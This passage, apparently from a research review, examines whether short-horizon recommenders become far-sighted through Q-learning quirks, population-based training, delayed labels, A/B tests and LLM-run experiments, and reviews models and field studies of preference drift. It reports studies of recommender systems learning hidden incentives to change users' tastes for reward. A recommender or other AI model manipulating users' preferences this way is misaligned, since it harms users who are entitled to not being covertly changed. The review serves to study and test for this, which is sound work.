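If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But a Q-learner tends to repeat itself. Most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0, while most of its defections follow defection and earn −1/2. Each average therefore reflects the history in which the learner usually makes that move, which leads it to overestimate the reward from cooperating.

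In three of five runs, the learner cooperated 80–90% of the time. Its average rewards for cooperating and defecting stayed close together in these runs because its choices kept closing the gap between them. When a cooperating learner explores by defecting, it gets 1/2, which may push the average for defecting above the average for cooperating. The learner then defects repeatedly, getting −1/2 each time, until the average for defecting falls again and it returns to cooperating. In the runs that failed the test, both averages ended up around −0.07. A learner that cooperates a fraction f of the time has an overall average reward of −(1 − f)/2, so −0.07 corresponds to cooperating 86% of the time.

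This failure occurred only when Krueger and colleagues gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and getting −1/2, and set its first state to "cooperated". Otherwise, it always learned to defect. With this start, 10 of 30 runs, including the original five, ended in mostly cooperative behaviour, and the behaviour persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. A myopic Q-learner can therefore fail the test for a long time, but this result doesn't show that such failures are common.

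In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues later developed a theory that helps explain this pattern. They study environments where rewards depend on a learner's policy as well as its action. Recommenders are one of their examples. A person may avoid clicking on a cat video because they know their feed will then fill up with cat videos, so the success of the recommendation depends partly on how the recommender usually responds to clicks.

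The simplest case in their paper is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A person can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the person to take that box alone. Whatever the predictor did, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one, but people whose policy is to take one box end up with more money. In Bell and colleagues' version, the rewards are 0 or 10 for taking one box and 5 or 15 for taking both. Dividing these by ten and subtracting one gives the rewards in Krueger and colleagues' game, where taking one box corresponds to cooperating.

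Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this type keeps exploring and settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the learner takes is the best available, given that it follows that policy. In the prisoner's dilemma test, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating no matter how often the learner cooperates, so always defecting is the only ratifiable policy and Q-learning can't settle on cooperation.

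However, a learner may never settle. Bell and colleagues' conditions on how often a learner takes each action in the long run don't rule out one that cooperates almost all the time but keeps switching to defection and back. The persistent failures closely resemble this, except that Krueger and colleagues' learner kept exploring at a constant rate, while the theory assumes that exploration fades.

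### The same mistake in a click log

The A/B system made a similar mistake when it had no record of what the user last saw and learned from average click rates in a coin-toss log. Whether it makes this mistake depends on the mix and order of items in the log.

Suppose first that the service chose each past recommendation at random, picking B with probability b. A preceding B lowers the click rate on A from 0.5 to 0.3 and raises the rate on B from 0.4 to 0.8, so the average rates are 0.5 − 0.2b for A and 0.4 + 0.4b for B. B has the higher average rate when b exceeds one sixth.

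| Past recommendations | Click rate, A | Click rate, B | Myopic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B, in random order | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| 90% A, in random order | 0.48 | 0.44 | A |
| 90% A, with half the Bs directly after another B | 0.49 | 0.60 | B |

When 90% of a randomly ordered log is A, the system stays with A and misses the extra clicks that B would bring in the long run.

In the first two rows, what the user saw last has no effect on which item comes next. A log from a working recommender is unlikely to look like that, because recommenders tend to show a user more of the same. In the last row, B is as rare as in the row above, but half of its appearances come directly after another B. Those appearances reach users who have already acquired a taste for B, so B's average rises to 0.60, and this correlation alone is enough to make the system recommend B. In the prisoner's dilemma,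 the learner cooperates only if its successive moves are correlated in this way, because when moves come in random order, defecting averages half a point more whatever the mix of cooperation and defection.

The mistake makes the system favour whichever item happens to look better in its old log than it really is, which isn't reliably the far-sighted choice. Adding the last recommendation to the model's inputs would fix this, since the model could then learn the four click rates separately. Commercial rankers such as X's use a record of each user's behaviour, which should reduce the problem. But a click history is an incomplete guide to tastes, and the model will average over whatever the history leaves out.

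### A simulated news service

The unit tests contain no users, so Krueger and colleagues built a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article to see whether similar effects could appear in a recommender. Each user type has a level of interest in each type of article and a level of loyalty, which determines how often those users visit.

At each step, the simulation draws a visitor, with loyal types more likely to appear. A small neural network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, predicts which article the visitor will select and puts an article in the top position on the basis of that prediction. The visitor then selects an article according to their interests, and the network learns from the result. Finally, two things change:

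- The user type's loyalty rises in proportion to its interest in the top article, at a rate of 0.03. This represents people returning to a service that suits them.
- Its interest in the top article's topic rises by 0.003, and the simulation then rescales all its interests, so the others shrink slightly. This represents the effect of repeated exposure, as with fake news.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without it, using 20 learners per trial and the same random seeds for both sets. Every learner started with the same user population in its own copy of the environment. Every ten steps, population-based training selected learners by accuracy. It copied their networks without changing any hyperparameters, so any effect came from selecting among learned behaviours.

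With population-based training, accuracy improved faster and reached a higher level. Both the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests also changed more overall. The user base typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

Faster drift alone doesn't show that the learners picked up an incentive, because anything that improves accuracy also speeds up drift. Interest in the top article always rises in this simulation, and an accurate recommender tends to put the same topic on top repeatedly. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners at equal levels of accuracy. Learners with population-based training caused less drift than the others at low accuracy and more only above 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

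This comparison is better, but accuracy is still partly a result of drift. A more uniform audience is easier to predict, so two learners with the same accuracy may have reached it in different ways. The result also held only when the user types in the simulation began with roughly equal shares of visits and loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues suspect that if interests change too quickly, a learner has to keep revising its predictions and selection can't exploit the shift.

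Farquhar and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by repeating the simulation with 100 random seeds and varying how population-based training scored the recommenders. In one version, it scored each recommender as if users still had their original interests, so changing those interests gave the recommender no advantage in selection. Interests then drifted less by the end of training, while accuracy was about the same and the user base changed at a similar rate. Selection had therefore caused part of the drift by rewarding it.

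Much of the drift remained, however, as a side-effect shift. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' interests somewhat, and accurate recommenders changed them more, whether or not selection rewarded the change.

### From one parameter to a real ranker

These experiments show that γ = 0, or a loss that covers only the current response, doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. They are weaker evidence of how often commercial recommenders behave non-myopically. Krueger and colleagues call the news simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality", and they chose its rules so that recommendations would change users.

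The prisoner's dilemma makes far-sighted behaviour unusually easy to find. A learner with one parameter can only cooperate more or less often, so a large random population already contains good cooperators and selection only has to preserve them. A ranker may have millions of parameters or more, and few random variations in them would change users' tastes in a way that increases its reward. The benefit is also much easier to detect in the game, because cooperating always loses half a point and gains a full point at the next step. A change in what a person likes might take months to affect their clicks, and many other things would affect those clicks in the meantime.

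*ELBO_TDS* (2025) describes some of those other influences, including flash sales, marketing campaigns and the seasons. Because user behaviour changes so quickly, companies commonly fine-tune their rankers on new data every hour or every day. This routine continues training one model. Unless it also involves selecting among competing models, it is more like the plain learners that passed the supervised test than like population-based training.

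Engineers can still introduce selection through their work on a system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which Krueger co-wrote, suggests that repeatedly training, retraining and tuning short-term rankers "might" push them towards long-term manipulative strategies that raise a company's profits. The suggestion follows naturally from the unit tests, but the paper reports no new experiment to support it.

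Others doubt that the pressure would be strong enough. Carlsmith accepts that outer loops can reward sacrifices across episodes, but notes that they may exert far weaker pressure than gradient descent. *Non-myopia stories* treats ordinary hyperparameter tuning as an informal kind of meta-learning, and leaves open whether it selects strongly enough to produce far-sighted models. An engineer who tries twenty learning rates and keeps the best model selects only once, and can affect the models' behaviour only through the learning rate. By contrast, Farquhar and colleagues' simulation selected every ten steps for 2,000 steps, or about 200 times, and copied whole networks each time.

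The unit tests can't establish whether a recommender already in use has picked up the incentive. Krueger explains in *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* that they evaluate learning algorithms and are difficult to apply to a finished model. A platform could instead run a unit test on its own training and selection procedure, or repeat Farquhar and colleagues' comparison in a more realistic simulation. Outside researchers would struggle to do either without access to the platform's systems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that even Twitter, which published parts of its code, withheld its models' weights.

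## Can a supervised ranker become far-sighted through its labels or through A/B tests?

Whether a ranker is myopic depends on which outcomes count in its ranking, not on whether it is supervised. A supervised model can learn to predict whether a user will come back next week in much the same way as it learns to predict a click. If the platform then ranks items by that prediction, the system has a one-week horizon without reinforcement learning or population-based training.

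### A label that takes a week to fill in

Pinterest has built such a ranker. Its users find images, called Pins, which they can save to their profiles and revisit later. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica et al., 2025) describes how the company trains the ranker to predict these revisits.

The ranker orders the suggestions below a Pin the user has tapped, a part of the service that handles about half of Pinterest's traffic. It is a neural network with several outputs, called heads, that each predict one action, such as a save or a click through to a website. Jiang and colleagues added a head that predicts whether the user will both save a Pin and revisit it. They made the labels by matching each logged save with the same user's later activity on their profile. A save counts as revisited if the user taps the Pin there 0 to 6 days after saving it, or scrolls past it there on the day of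 the save. They trained the new head with binary cross-entropy, also called log loss, which is the same loss used in ordinary click prediction.

The ranker adds this prediction to its usual weighted sum of predicted responses. Results were best when the prediction's weight was 1.27 times the weight on saves. A Pin that fewer people would save can therefore rank higher if more people would come back to it.

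Pinterest tested the new ranker for two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Taps on saved Pins within seven days rose by 1.18% per user, total time on the service by 0.39% and active users by 0.10%. Among saves, topics with high predicted revisits, such as beauty and architecture, gained the most, while finance and health did worst.

A ranker trained on the next response gets no credit if a Pin leaves someone with a lasting interest in pottery. The revisit head does raise the Pin's score if that interest brings the user back to it. In the causal diagram, a path now runs from the recommendation through later preferences to an outcome that counts toward the score. But only returns to the same Pin earn credit, so the original Pin gains nothing if the user clicks on other pottery Pins the following week. Most of these returns also happen quickly. Same-day views of saved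 Pins amount to 25.8% of saves, compared with about 4% for taps on the following six days.

Other labels record whether the user returns to the service. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) trains a model on several days of a user's history to predict whether the user will return the next day.

### Early behaviour as a forecast

Return visits take time to observe, and it's hard to tell which of many recommendations caused one. Platforms therefore use surrogates, early behaviours that predict a long-run outcome. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes several surrogates built for Pinterest's rankers.

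To find good ones, they studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. A model trained to spot these people from a single day of behaviour scored a person who made this change above one who didn't in 65–70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Saves and long explorations from one Pin to the next predicted the change. After controlling for the number of Pins seen, people who browsed lightly across many topics were less likely to make it.

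The main label built on these findings adds up what the user does after tapping a recommended Pin, until the session ends:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where rᵢ is the value of any save, download or screenshot at the i-th later event. This looks like the sum that reinforcement learning maximises, and the paper also writes its ideal objective in that form. But the code computes R from sessions that have already happened, and the ranker learns to predict it from these examples. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues describe the signals as supervised and say that the method avoids policy-gradient training.

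In tests of three to four weeks on the home feed, a version of this label based on downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. Training rewards the ranker only for what happens in the session, so it gets no direct reward for a change in taste that appears a month later. Engineers chose the label because it correlates with retention, but the evidence for this is partly observational. For example, people with longer sessions return sooner, perhaps because they already liked the service more.

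Another reward bears more directly on preferences. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues represent each user's established interests as clusters of similar Pins, and call a Pin a new use case if it is unlike all of them. If a user engages with such a Pin, that example counts double in training. With this change, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more use cases rose by 0.18%. The label is immediate, so the system's horizon stays the same, but its designers deliberately reward engagement outside a user's known interests. The result doesn't show whether users acquired new tastes or found material for tastes they already had.

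### The follow-up matters

Training on labels that cover later behaviour still differs from full reinforcement learning, because the labels record what followed an item under the recommender running at the time. Suppose the service with items A and B labels each recommendation with the current click plus the next one. The user has just seen an A. The running system follows an A with another A, and it follows a B with another B with probability b and with an A otherwise.

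Showing A is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks. Showing B is worth 0.4 + 0.8b + 0.3(1 − b), or 0.7 + 0.5b, which is more than 1.0 only if b is above 0.6. If the running system detects the new taste at once, b is 1, and a supervised ranker would learn to switch the user to B, provided the log contained enough trials of B. If the system updates its record of each user only overnight, b may be close to 0. The ranker would then learn that B isn't worth showing, because the running system rarely showed B after the user's taste changed.

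Q-learning with a high enough discount factor could find the better sequence from the same trial data, because it estimates the value of the best follow-up. The supervised ranker's far-sightedness depends on what earlier versions of the system happened to do.

### Choosing between versions

In an A/B test, a platform randomly assigns users to different versions of a service and compares the results. Users normally stay in one group for the whole test, so each version serves people it has already influenced. If a version changes its users' tastes so that they return more often, its results improve. Krueger and colleagues' remedy of moving learners between environments worked by breaking this link between a learner's influence and its later results.

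Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, set out the structure formally for YouTube. Let Φ stand for everything that engineers decide about a ranker, including its architecture and the definition of its reward. Training finds the parameters θ that minimise a loss L on logged data D, and the platform then looks for the Φ whose trained model does best on a live metric M:

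θ*(Φ) = argmin over θ of L(D; θ, Φ),

Φ* = argmax over Φ of M(θ*(Φ)).

The second line is an outer loop. If M measures long-term use, a design that changes users in a profitable way can win even when L covers only the next click. YouTube's ranker already uses reinforcement learning, so its results don't test whether an outer loop can make a myopic ranker far-sighted.

Pinterest's rankers are a closer match. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues tune the weights in the ranking score separately from the model, using the search software HyperOPT, to try to improve retention without changing immediate engagement. They also revise labels when later results are poor. One label penalised Pins that users opened and abandoned within a second. Home-feed metrics improved at first, but longer measurement showed retention falling among less active users. The team changed the threshold to half a second for those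 users, and both less active and more active users then did well in a month-long test. The label covered only the current session, and the team took retention into account by rejecting the first version.

The time horizon of such choices depends on the metric. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that platforms typically base launch decisions on one or two weeks of data. Teams may also have 6- to 12-month goals, which they measure against a holdout, a group of users who don't receive the new features.

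### How strong is the selection?

Evidence on industry practice comes mainly from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, summarised in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The table compares this practice with one of the original uses of population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues applied to a translation model.

| | Population-based training | A/B testing on large platforms |
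|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 32 models at once | 10,000 to over 100,000 tests a year across all features |
| Length of a trial | 2,000 training steps | 3 days to 3 months, often 2 weeks or less |
| Frequency of selection | Up to 200 times in one run | About 1 to 10 tests a week for a YouTube ranking team without AI agents |
| What spreads | All of a winner's parameters and hyperparameters | The change under test |

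The annual totals exaggerate A/B testing's influence relative to training, because they include tests of buttons, prices and notifications. A decision to launch or drop one variant carries at most one bit of information, so ten thousand decisions provide at most 10,000 bits, spread over an entire product. A/B tests are also limited to changes that somebody has already thought of. By comparison, a single training run of Pinterest's revisit model used about 6.6 billion examples, and gradient training can adjust every parameter in response to them.

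Even the weights in a ranking score are hard to tune for retention, though they are far fewer than a network's parameters. Cunningham and colleagues report that tuning them would take many large, long experiments, so platforms can test only a small share of the possible combinations. Zheng and Zhao (2025) found that A/B tests are also often biased towards the version already in use, which has most of the traffic, and underestimate the new one.

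However, a few bits of information from A/B tests can have a large effect when people choose the candidates well. Population-based training relies on chance to produce a useful variation, whereas an engineer can design one, as Pinterest's engineers did when they rewarded engagement with new use cases. The engineer may not be thinking about users' preferences, but Carroll and colleagues point out that whoever chooses a recommender to deploy is implicitly choosing which internal states to induce in its users.

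### Would a two-week test notice?

Changes in ranking affect the number of daily active users slowly. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop estimated that on social media the effect takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If it approaches that size exponentially, about 15% of the eventual effect is visible after one week, 28% after two weeks and 75% after two months.

Suppose a new ranker gives 1% of users a lasting taste that makes them 5% more active. Average activity eventually rises by 0.05%, but after two weeks it has risen by only 0.014%. Several of the site-wide results in Wang, Wu and colleagues' YouTube tests have a margin of error of about ±0.03 percentage points. With that margin, about 15% of two-week tests would show a statistically significant gain for this ranker. The figure would be 2.5% for a ranker with no effect and about 90% for one that produced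 the full 0.05% rise from the first day.

Selection would therefore favour the change in taste a little, and quick improvements far more. Longer experiments would reduce the difference, and at least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or more. But *SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, reports that teams usually end long holdouts without learning anything.

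If a change reduces clicks at first, as the first B does, a test would also have to run long enough for the later gains to exceed the initial loss. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that such reversals are rare. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months of data in 95% of 200 tests. This suggests that most changes that platforms try produce gains either early or not at all, although two months is too short to rule out slower reversals. The workshop participants also acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce and that platforms mostly reserve long experiments for their biggest changes.

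Surrogates let a short test stand in for a long one, but they introduce a different error. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a team that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 activity will rise, but its old relationship with day-60 activity may no longer hold.

### When software runs the tests

Large language models (LLMs) are now speeding up the outer loop. At YouTube, Wang, Wu and colleagues use one LLM agent to propose changes to a ranker and another to choose, once a day, which changes to test on live traffic. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, and engineers review the results. In one case, the agents tuned four settings of the reward using only live metrics. They found an improvement in two weeks, after engineers had tried for months without success.

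The Chinese video company Kuaishou goes further by using A/B results as "the authoritative reward signal" for its agents, as *AgentX* (2026) describes. In three weeks, its system turned 374 ideas into 100 live tests and 10 changes good enough to launch, which together raised time in the app by 0.561%. The system also records why each failed test failed and uses that record to propose new tests, so it learns more from a test than whether it succeeded.

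Most automated search still happens offline. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports that an automated system at the Chinese company NetEase completed 1,586 evaluations, but it documents only nine launches. An offline evaluation scores a model on users' past behaviour, so it can't reward the model for changing those users. Engineers at NetEase still choose which candidates go into live tests. The system also has a weakness that Zhang, Chen and Xiao call the "KEEP ratchet". Each accepted model becomes the baseline for the next, so lucky measurements can accumulate and look like progress.

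### Better service or different users?

A version that wins on retention may simply serve people better. In the clearest published cases where short and long tests disagree, the version with better content won in the long run. Sigerson and colleagues recount that YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. Facebook did the reverse for some users by removing several quality terms from their ranking, including one against clickbait. Those users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

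A myopic ranker would have chosen wrongly in both cases, and selection on long-run results corrected the choice. The mix of users can change while each person's tastes stay the same, for example when people who dislike clickbait leave a service that is full of it. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a service whose users are less likely to quit when recommendations are good. In this model, the user base keeps changing until arrivals and departures balance.

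Other long experiments do show people changing. Google has measured "ad blindness", users' learned habit of ignoring ads, and found that such learned effects were still growing after many weeks. Pinterest's tests measured visits, saves and time, which could rise because users had changed or because they were shown different items. To tell these apart, a platform could give both groups the same recommender after the test ended. If the groups still behaved differently while seeing the same kinds of items, the users themselves would have changed, though they might have formed a habit or learned something about the service rather than developed a new taste.

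## Do short-horizon recommenders shift preferences without any incentive to?

Users' tastes could change even on a platform with a strictly myopic ranker, no delayed labels and no selection among models. Suppose that, in the example with items A and B, a user who has just seen an A clicks on B with probability 0.55 instead of 0.4, and the other three numbers stay the same. The myopic system shows B at once, because the probability of a click on another A is only 0.5. The user's chance of clicking on another B is then 0.8, against 0.3 for an A, so the system keeps showing B. Ten recommendations bring 0.55 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.75 expected clicks. A far-sighted system would make the same ten choices, so an observer could not tell the two apart.

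For the myopic system, though, the change in taste is a side-effect shift, because the system chose B only for the immediate click. Such a shift requires only that a system shows people what they like now and that people come to like what they see. Several researchers have modelled how far a user's preferences can shift under these two conditions.

### Interest that feeds on itself

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind study, models a user's interest in each item a at time t as a number, μₜ(a), that is positive if the user likes the item and negative if the user dislikes it. The number has no upper or lower limit. Each time the system shows an item, the user's interest in it may rise or fall, partly by chance.

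The study distinguishes two ways a user's interests can drift without limit from their starting point μ₀. They are weakly degenerate if the distance ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ is certain to exceed every limit eventually, even if it sometimes shrinks again. They are strongly degenerate if the distance is certain to grow to infinity, meaning that it eventually stays above every limit.

Apart from a technical continuity condition, weak degeneracy requires only a level of interest above which another showing always has some chance of raising interest, and below which it always has some chance of lowering it. Interest then has some minimum chance of leaving any bounded range within a set number of showings, so over unlimited time it leaves. Strong degeneracy has two further conditions. No single showing may move interest by more than a fixed amount. A showing must also raise interest on average by at least some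 fixed amount once interest is high enough, and lower it on average by at least some fixed amount once interest is low enough.

Neither theorem involves the recommender's objective. If interest in an item meets the strong conditions, a system that keeps showing the item can affect only how fast that interest diverges.

To compare how fast interests drift, Jiang and colleagues simulated a user and 100 items. At each of 5,000 steps, the system shows five items, and the user clicks on each with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's interest in that item. An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, and an interest of 2 gives 88%. Interest in item a changes by δ(a) if the user clicks on it, and by −δ(a) if the user sees it without clicking. The simulation draws each δ(a) at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and each initial interest between −1 and 1. The table lists the five systems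 from fastest to slowest drift, averaged over 30 runs.

| System | Which five items it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those with the largest δ |
| Oracle | Those the user currently likes most |
| Thompson sampling | Those that come out highest when it draws a plausible click rate for each item |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | Those with the highest observed click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items |
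| Random | Any five |

Oracle is a perfect next-item recommender that ranks items by the user's exact interests and has no reward for raising them. It still shifted those interests faster than every system except Optimal Oracle, which ranks items by how much showing each one can change the user's interest. Since Oracle greedily maximizes current interest and Optimal Oracle greedily maximizes its growth, the gap between them approximates the added effect of far-sightedness.

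The size of that gap follows roughly from the study's formula for long-run speed, √(Σδ²), where the sum is over the items a system keeps showing. With typical values of δ, the formula gives about 0.021 per step for Optimal Oracle and 0.013 for Oracle, and the corresponding formula for random recommendations gives less than 0.003. By this estimate, drift is more than four times as fast under Oracle, which ranks by the current click, as under random recommendations, and about 60% faster still under Optimal Oracle, which ranks by growth.

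However, Optimal Oracle is only a rough stand-in for a far-sighted system. It ignores the user's current interest, and the user initially dislikes about half of the items with the largest δ. Showing these items mostly makes the user dislike them more, which loses clicks. Showing items whose click rate is falling towards zero can't maximise long-term engagement, though Jiang and colleagues describe Optimal Oracle as maximising it.

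A better far-sighted system would look for items that the user already likes a little and could soon like much more. Suppose one item starts with an interest of 0.3 and a δ of 0.009, while another starts at 0.9 with a δ of 0.001. Their click rates are 57% and 71%, so Oracle ranks the second higher. After 500 showings each, ignoring chance variation, the first item's click rate would be about 91% and the second's about 76%. Oracle would miss this gain unless something else caused the first item to be shown.

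When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to Oracle's ranking, the user's preferences drifted faster, because fast-growing items were sometimes shown by chance and then ranked high enough to keep being shown. Adding more noise slowed the drift again. A larger pool of items sped up drift under both Oracles, which had more extreme items to choose from, but slowed it under the other three systems, which spread their recommendations across more items.

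Two features of the model make its users look more changeable than they are. The first concerns items with a negative δ, where a click lowers interest, as when somebody tires of a song. Interest in such an item tends to fall when positive and rise when negative, so it stays near zero. Under Jiang and colleagues' update rule, interest goes to plus or minus infinity only for items with a positive δ, although they write that it does so for every item.

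The other problem is that the interest scale has no upper limit. A user with interest of 4.6 in an item already clicks on it 99% of the time, so further growth makes almost no difference. With a δ of 0.005, an item that starts near the top of the range reaches 4.6 after roughly 900 showings. Much of the distance that the simulation records over 5,000 steps is therefore growth that barely affects clicks.

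### Drawn to the nearest item

In Jiang and colleagues' model, liking one item has no effect on liking another. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) instead describes tastes and items by their features, such as how much a film has of each genre. It represents a user's preferences as an arrow p of length 1, and each item as an arrow q of the same length. The user's liking for an item is p·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

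The model assumes biased assimilation, in which people move towards material they already agree with and away from material they don't. After seeing an item, the user's new preferences point in the direction of

p + η(p·q)q,

where η sets how impressionable the user is. The change is proportional to liking, so an item that the user loves pulls hard and an item that the user dislikes pushes.

If the system keeps showing the same mildly liked item, the user's preferences converge on that item. Each showing divides the tangent of the angle between the two arrows by 1 + η. With η = 0.1, the user's liking for the item rises from 0.5 to 0.83 after ten showings and to 0.97 after twenty.

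A myopic system in this model picks the item closest to the user's current preferences. Showing that item moves the user's preferences closer to it, so the system keeps picking it until they match. When many users start near the same item, their preferences become alike, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". Unlike polarisation, which splits a whole population between two poles, mode collapse can leave many separate clusters of similar users.

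They measure performance by regret, the total amount by which a user's liking for what the system showed fell short of the maximum possible. If the system picks any item that the user likes at all and shows nothing else, its regret stays below a fixed number however long it runs, because the user soon comes to like that item much more. A far-sighted system could therefore gain only a limited amount over a myopic one in this model, and hardly any of the large drift in preferences needs an incentive.

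Dean and Morgenstern prove that repeatedly recommending even the best available item moves the user away from their original preferences, unless the item matches those preferences exactly.

### A system that assumes tastes are fixed

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, study a recommender that has to learn about the user, unlike Oracle or the greedy system in Dean and Morgenstern. This recommender, a contextual bandit, estimates the user's preferences by fitting a line to all past responses, assuming that those preferences never change. In fact, each recommendation moves them slightly towards the item shown, though the effect shrinks as the user gains experience.

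In the long run, the estimate and the user's preferences converge on the same point despite the false assumption. That point is the average of the items the system shows, weighted by how often it shows them. A platform that checked its predictions would find them accurate and might conclude that it had discovered the user's taste, even though its recommendations had helped form it.

Whether the user's original taste still matters at that point depends on how greedy the system is, which is set by a parameter a. At a = 0 the system recommends at random, and as a grows it concentrates on the items with the highest predicted reward. Lankireddy and colleagues prove that below a certain value of a, all users end at the same point, whatever they liked at first. In an example with three items, users with three different starting tastes ended at the same point when a was 7 and at different points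 when it was 8. A greedier system preserves more of the initial differences between users, but does so by pulling each of them towards a narrow selection of items.

### What these models take for granted

All these results depend on an assumed rule for how exposure changes taste, and the rules differ. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, people move towards whatever they see, while Dean and Morgenstern's users move away from things they dislike. Dean and Morgenstern also point out that boredom works in the opposite direction from their model, because a bored user likes an item less after seeing more of it. A myopic system facing bored users would keep switching topics. None of the three studies fits its rule to measurements of real people, so they show that drift can happen without an incentive, and under which conditions, but not how common or how fast it is.

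Most of the models also have passive users. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), however, a person who notices their opinion drifting can gradually click on fewer recommendations, and the opinion then returns to where it began. In a follow-up that adds the influence of other people, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users who cut back prevent most long-run drift but consume less content, so the strategy suits people who care a lot about keeping their original opinion. The strategy also assumes that people can tell when their opinions are changing.

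*When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025), which adds confirmation bias and social networks, finds that more accurate recommendations tend to make echo chambers worse, because they show users more material that reinforces their existing views. For the same reason, Oracle outpaced the systems that still had to learn.

### The profile can change while the person doesn't

Studies that start from real data often measure something other than changes in preferences. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, used about a million film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users. They trained three recommendation algorithms on the ratings and let simulated versions of the users choose from the recommendations. They added the choices to each user's profile and retrained the algorithms, for 20 rounds in all.

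The mix of genres in people's profiles moved further from the original in each round under all three algorithms. The profiles of men and women also became more alike. Women had supplied only about a quarter of the ratings, and their profiles changed more because the algorithms mostly recommended films that men had rated.

Mansoury and colleagues state that the change is in the system's representation of users and not in their "intrinsic preferences". The simulation could not have shown a change in tastes, because its users pick films by their position in the list, with a higher chance for those near the top, and their own tastes play no part in the choice. The experiment does show that a system's representation of users can become distorted even when the users haven't changed, and that the system will then base its recommendations on that representation.

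### A campaign that retrained the recommender

A large field experiment has since found what looks like the same process among real users. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, ran a campaign encouraging users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, gently telling viewers that it was late. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyse the campaign's effects in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

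The platform ranks videos in the usual way, by a weighted sum of predicted responses. From 29 April to 6 May, it added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed, so it could add at most one clip. The average user receives about 400 recommendations a day.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 from outside it. Bedtime reminders reached 18.48% of the treated users and 2.26% of the others. The campaign raised use between 1 and 5 a.m. by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Both increases are averages across everyone assigned to the treatment, including the majority who never saw a reminder.

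Much of the effect outlasted the bonus. Night use was still 6.9% higher in the first week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth. Total use stayed up by a little under 1% for six weeks and then the effect faded, though it was close to the limit of what the sample could detect.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the ranker had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so their behaviour gave it little evidence to correct the mistake. The campaign made the ranker show them these videos, and it learned from their responses. After the bonus ended, it kept recommending more entertainment because its estimate of those users' interests had changed. On this account, the users' preferences did not change.

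To test whether the system or the person had changed, the study splits what people watch into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users play.

The number of recommendations reflects the system's choices, and the conversion rate (the share of recommendations that users play) reflects how users respond. If celebrities had given users a new taste for entertainment, conversion should have risen most for entertainment videos. If the ranker had revised its estimates, the main change should have been in what it recommended.

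The recommendations did shift in that pattern. Games rose from about 3.9% to 4.1% of the feed, and anime and sport also gained, while books, cars and news lost ground. Across 38 categories, those that had tended to appear with celebrity videos in people's feeds before the campaign gained the most (p < 0.001). Conversion also rose in most categories, but the increase was not clearly related to how closely a category was tied to celebrity content (p = 0.23). Luo and colleagues attribute the general rise in conversion to better matching within each category.

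They also checked for a broader change in how people felt about the platform. The app also offers live broadcasts, which are outside the ranking system that the campaign altered. Treated users watched no more of these than other users did, which is evidence against a general increase in attachment.

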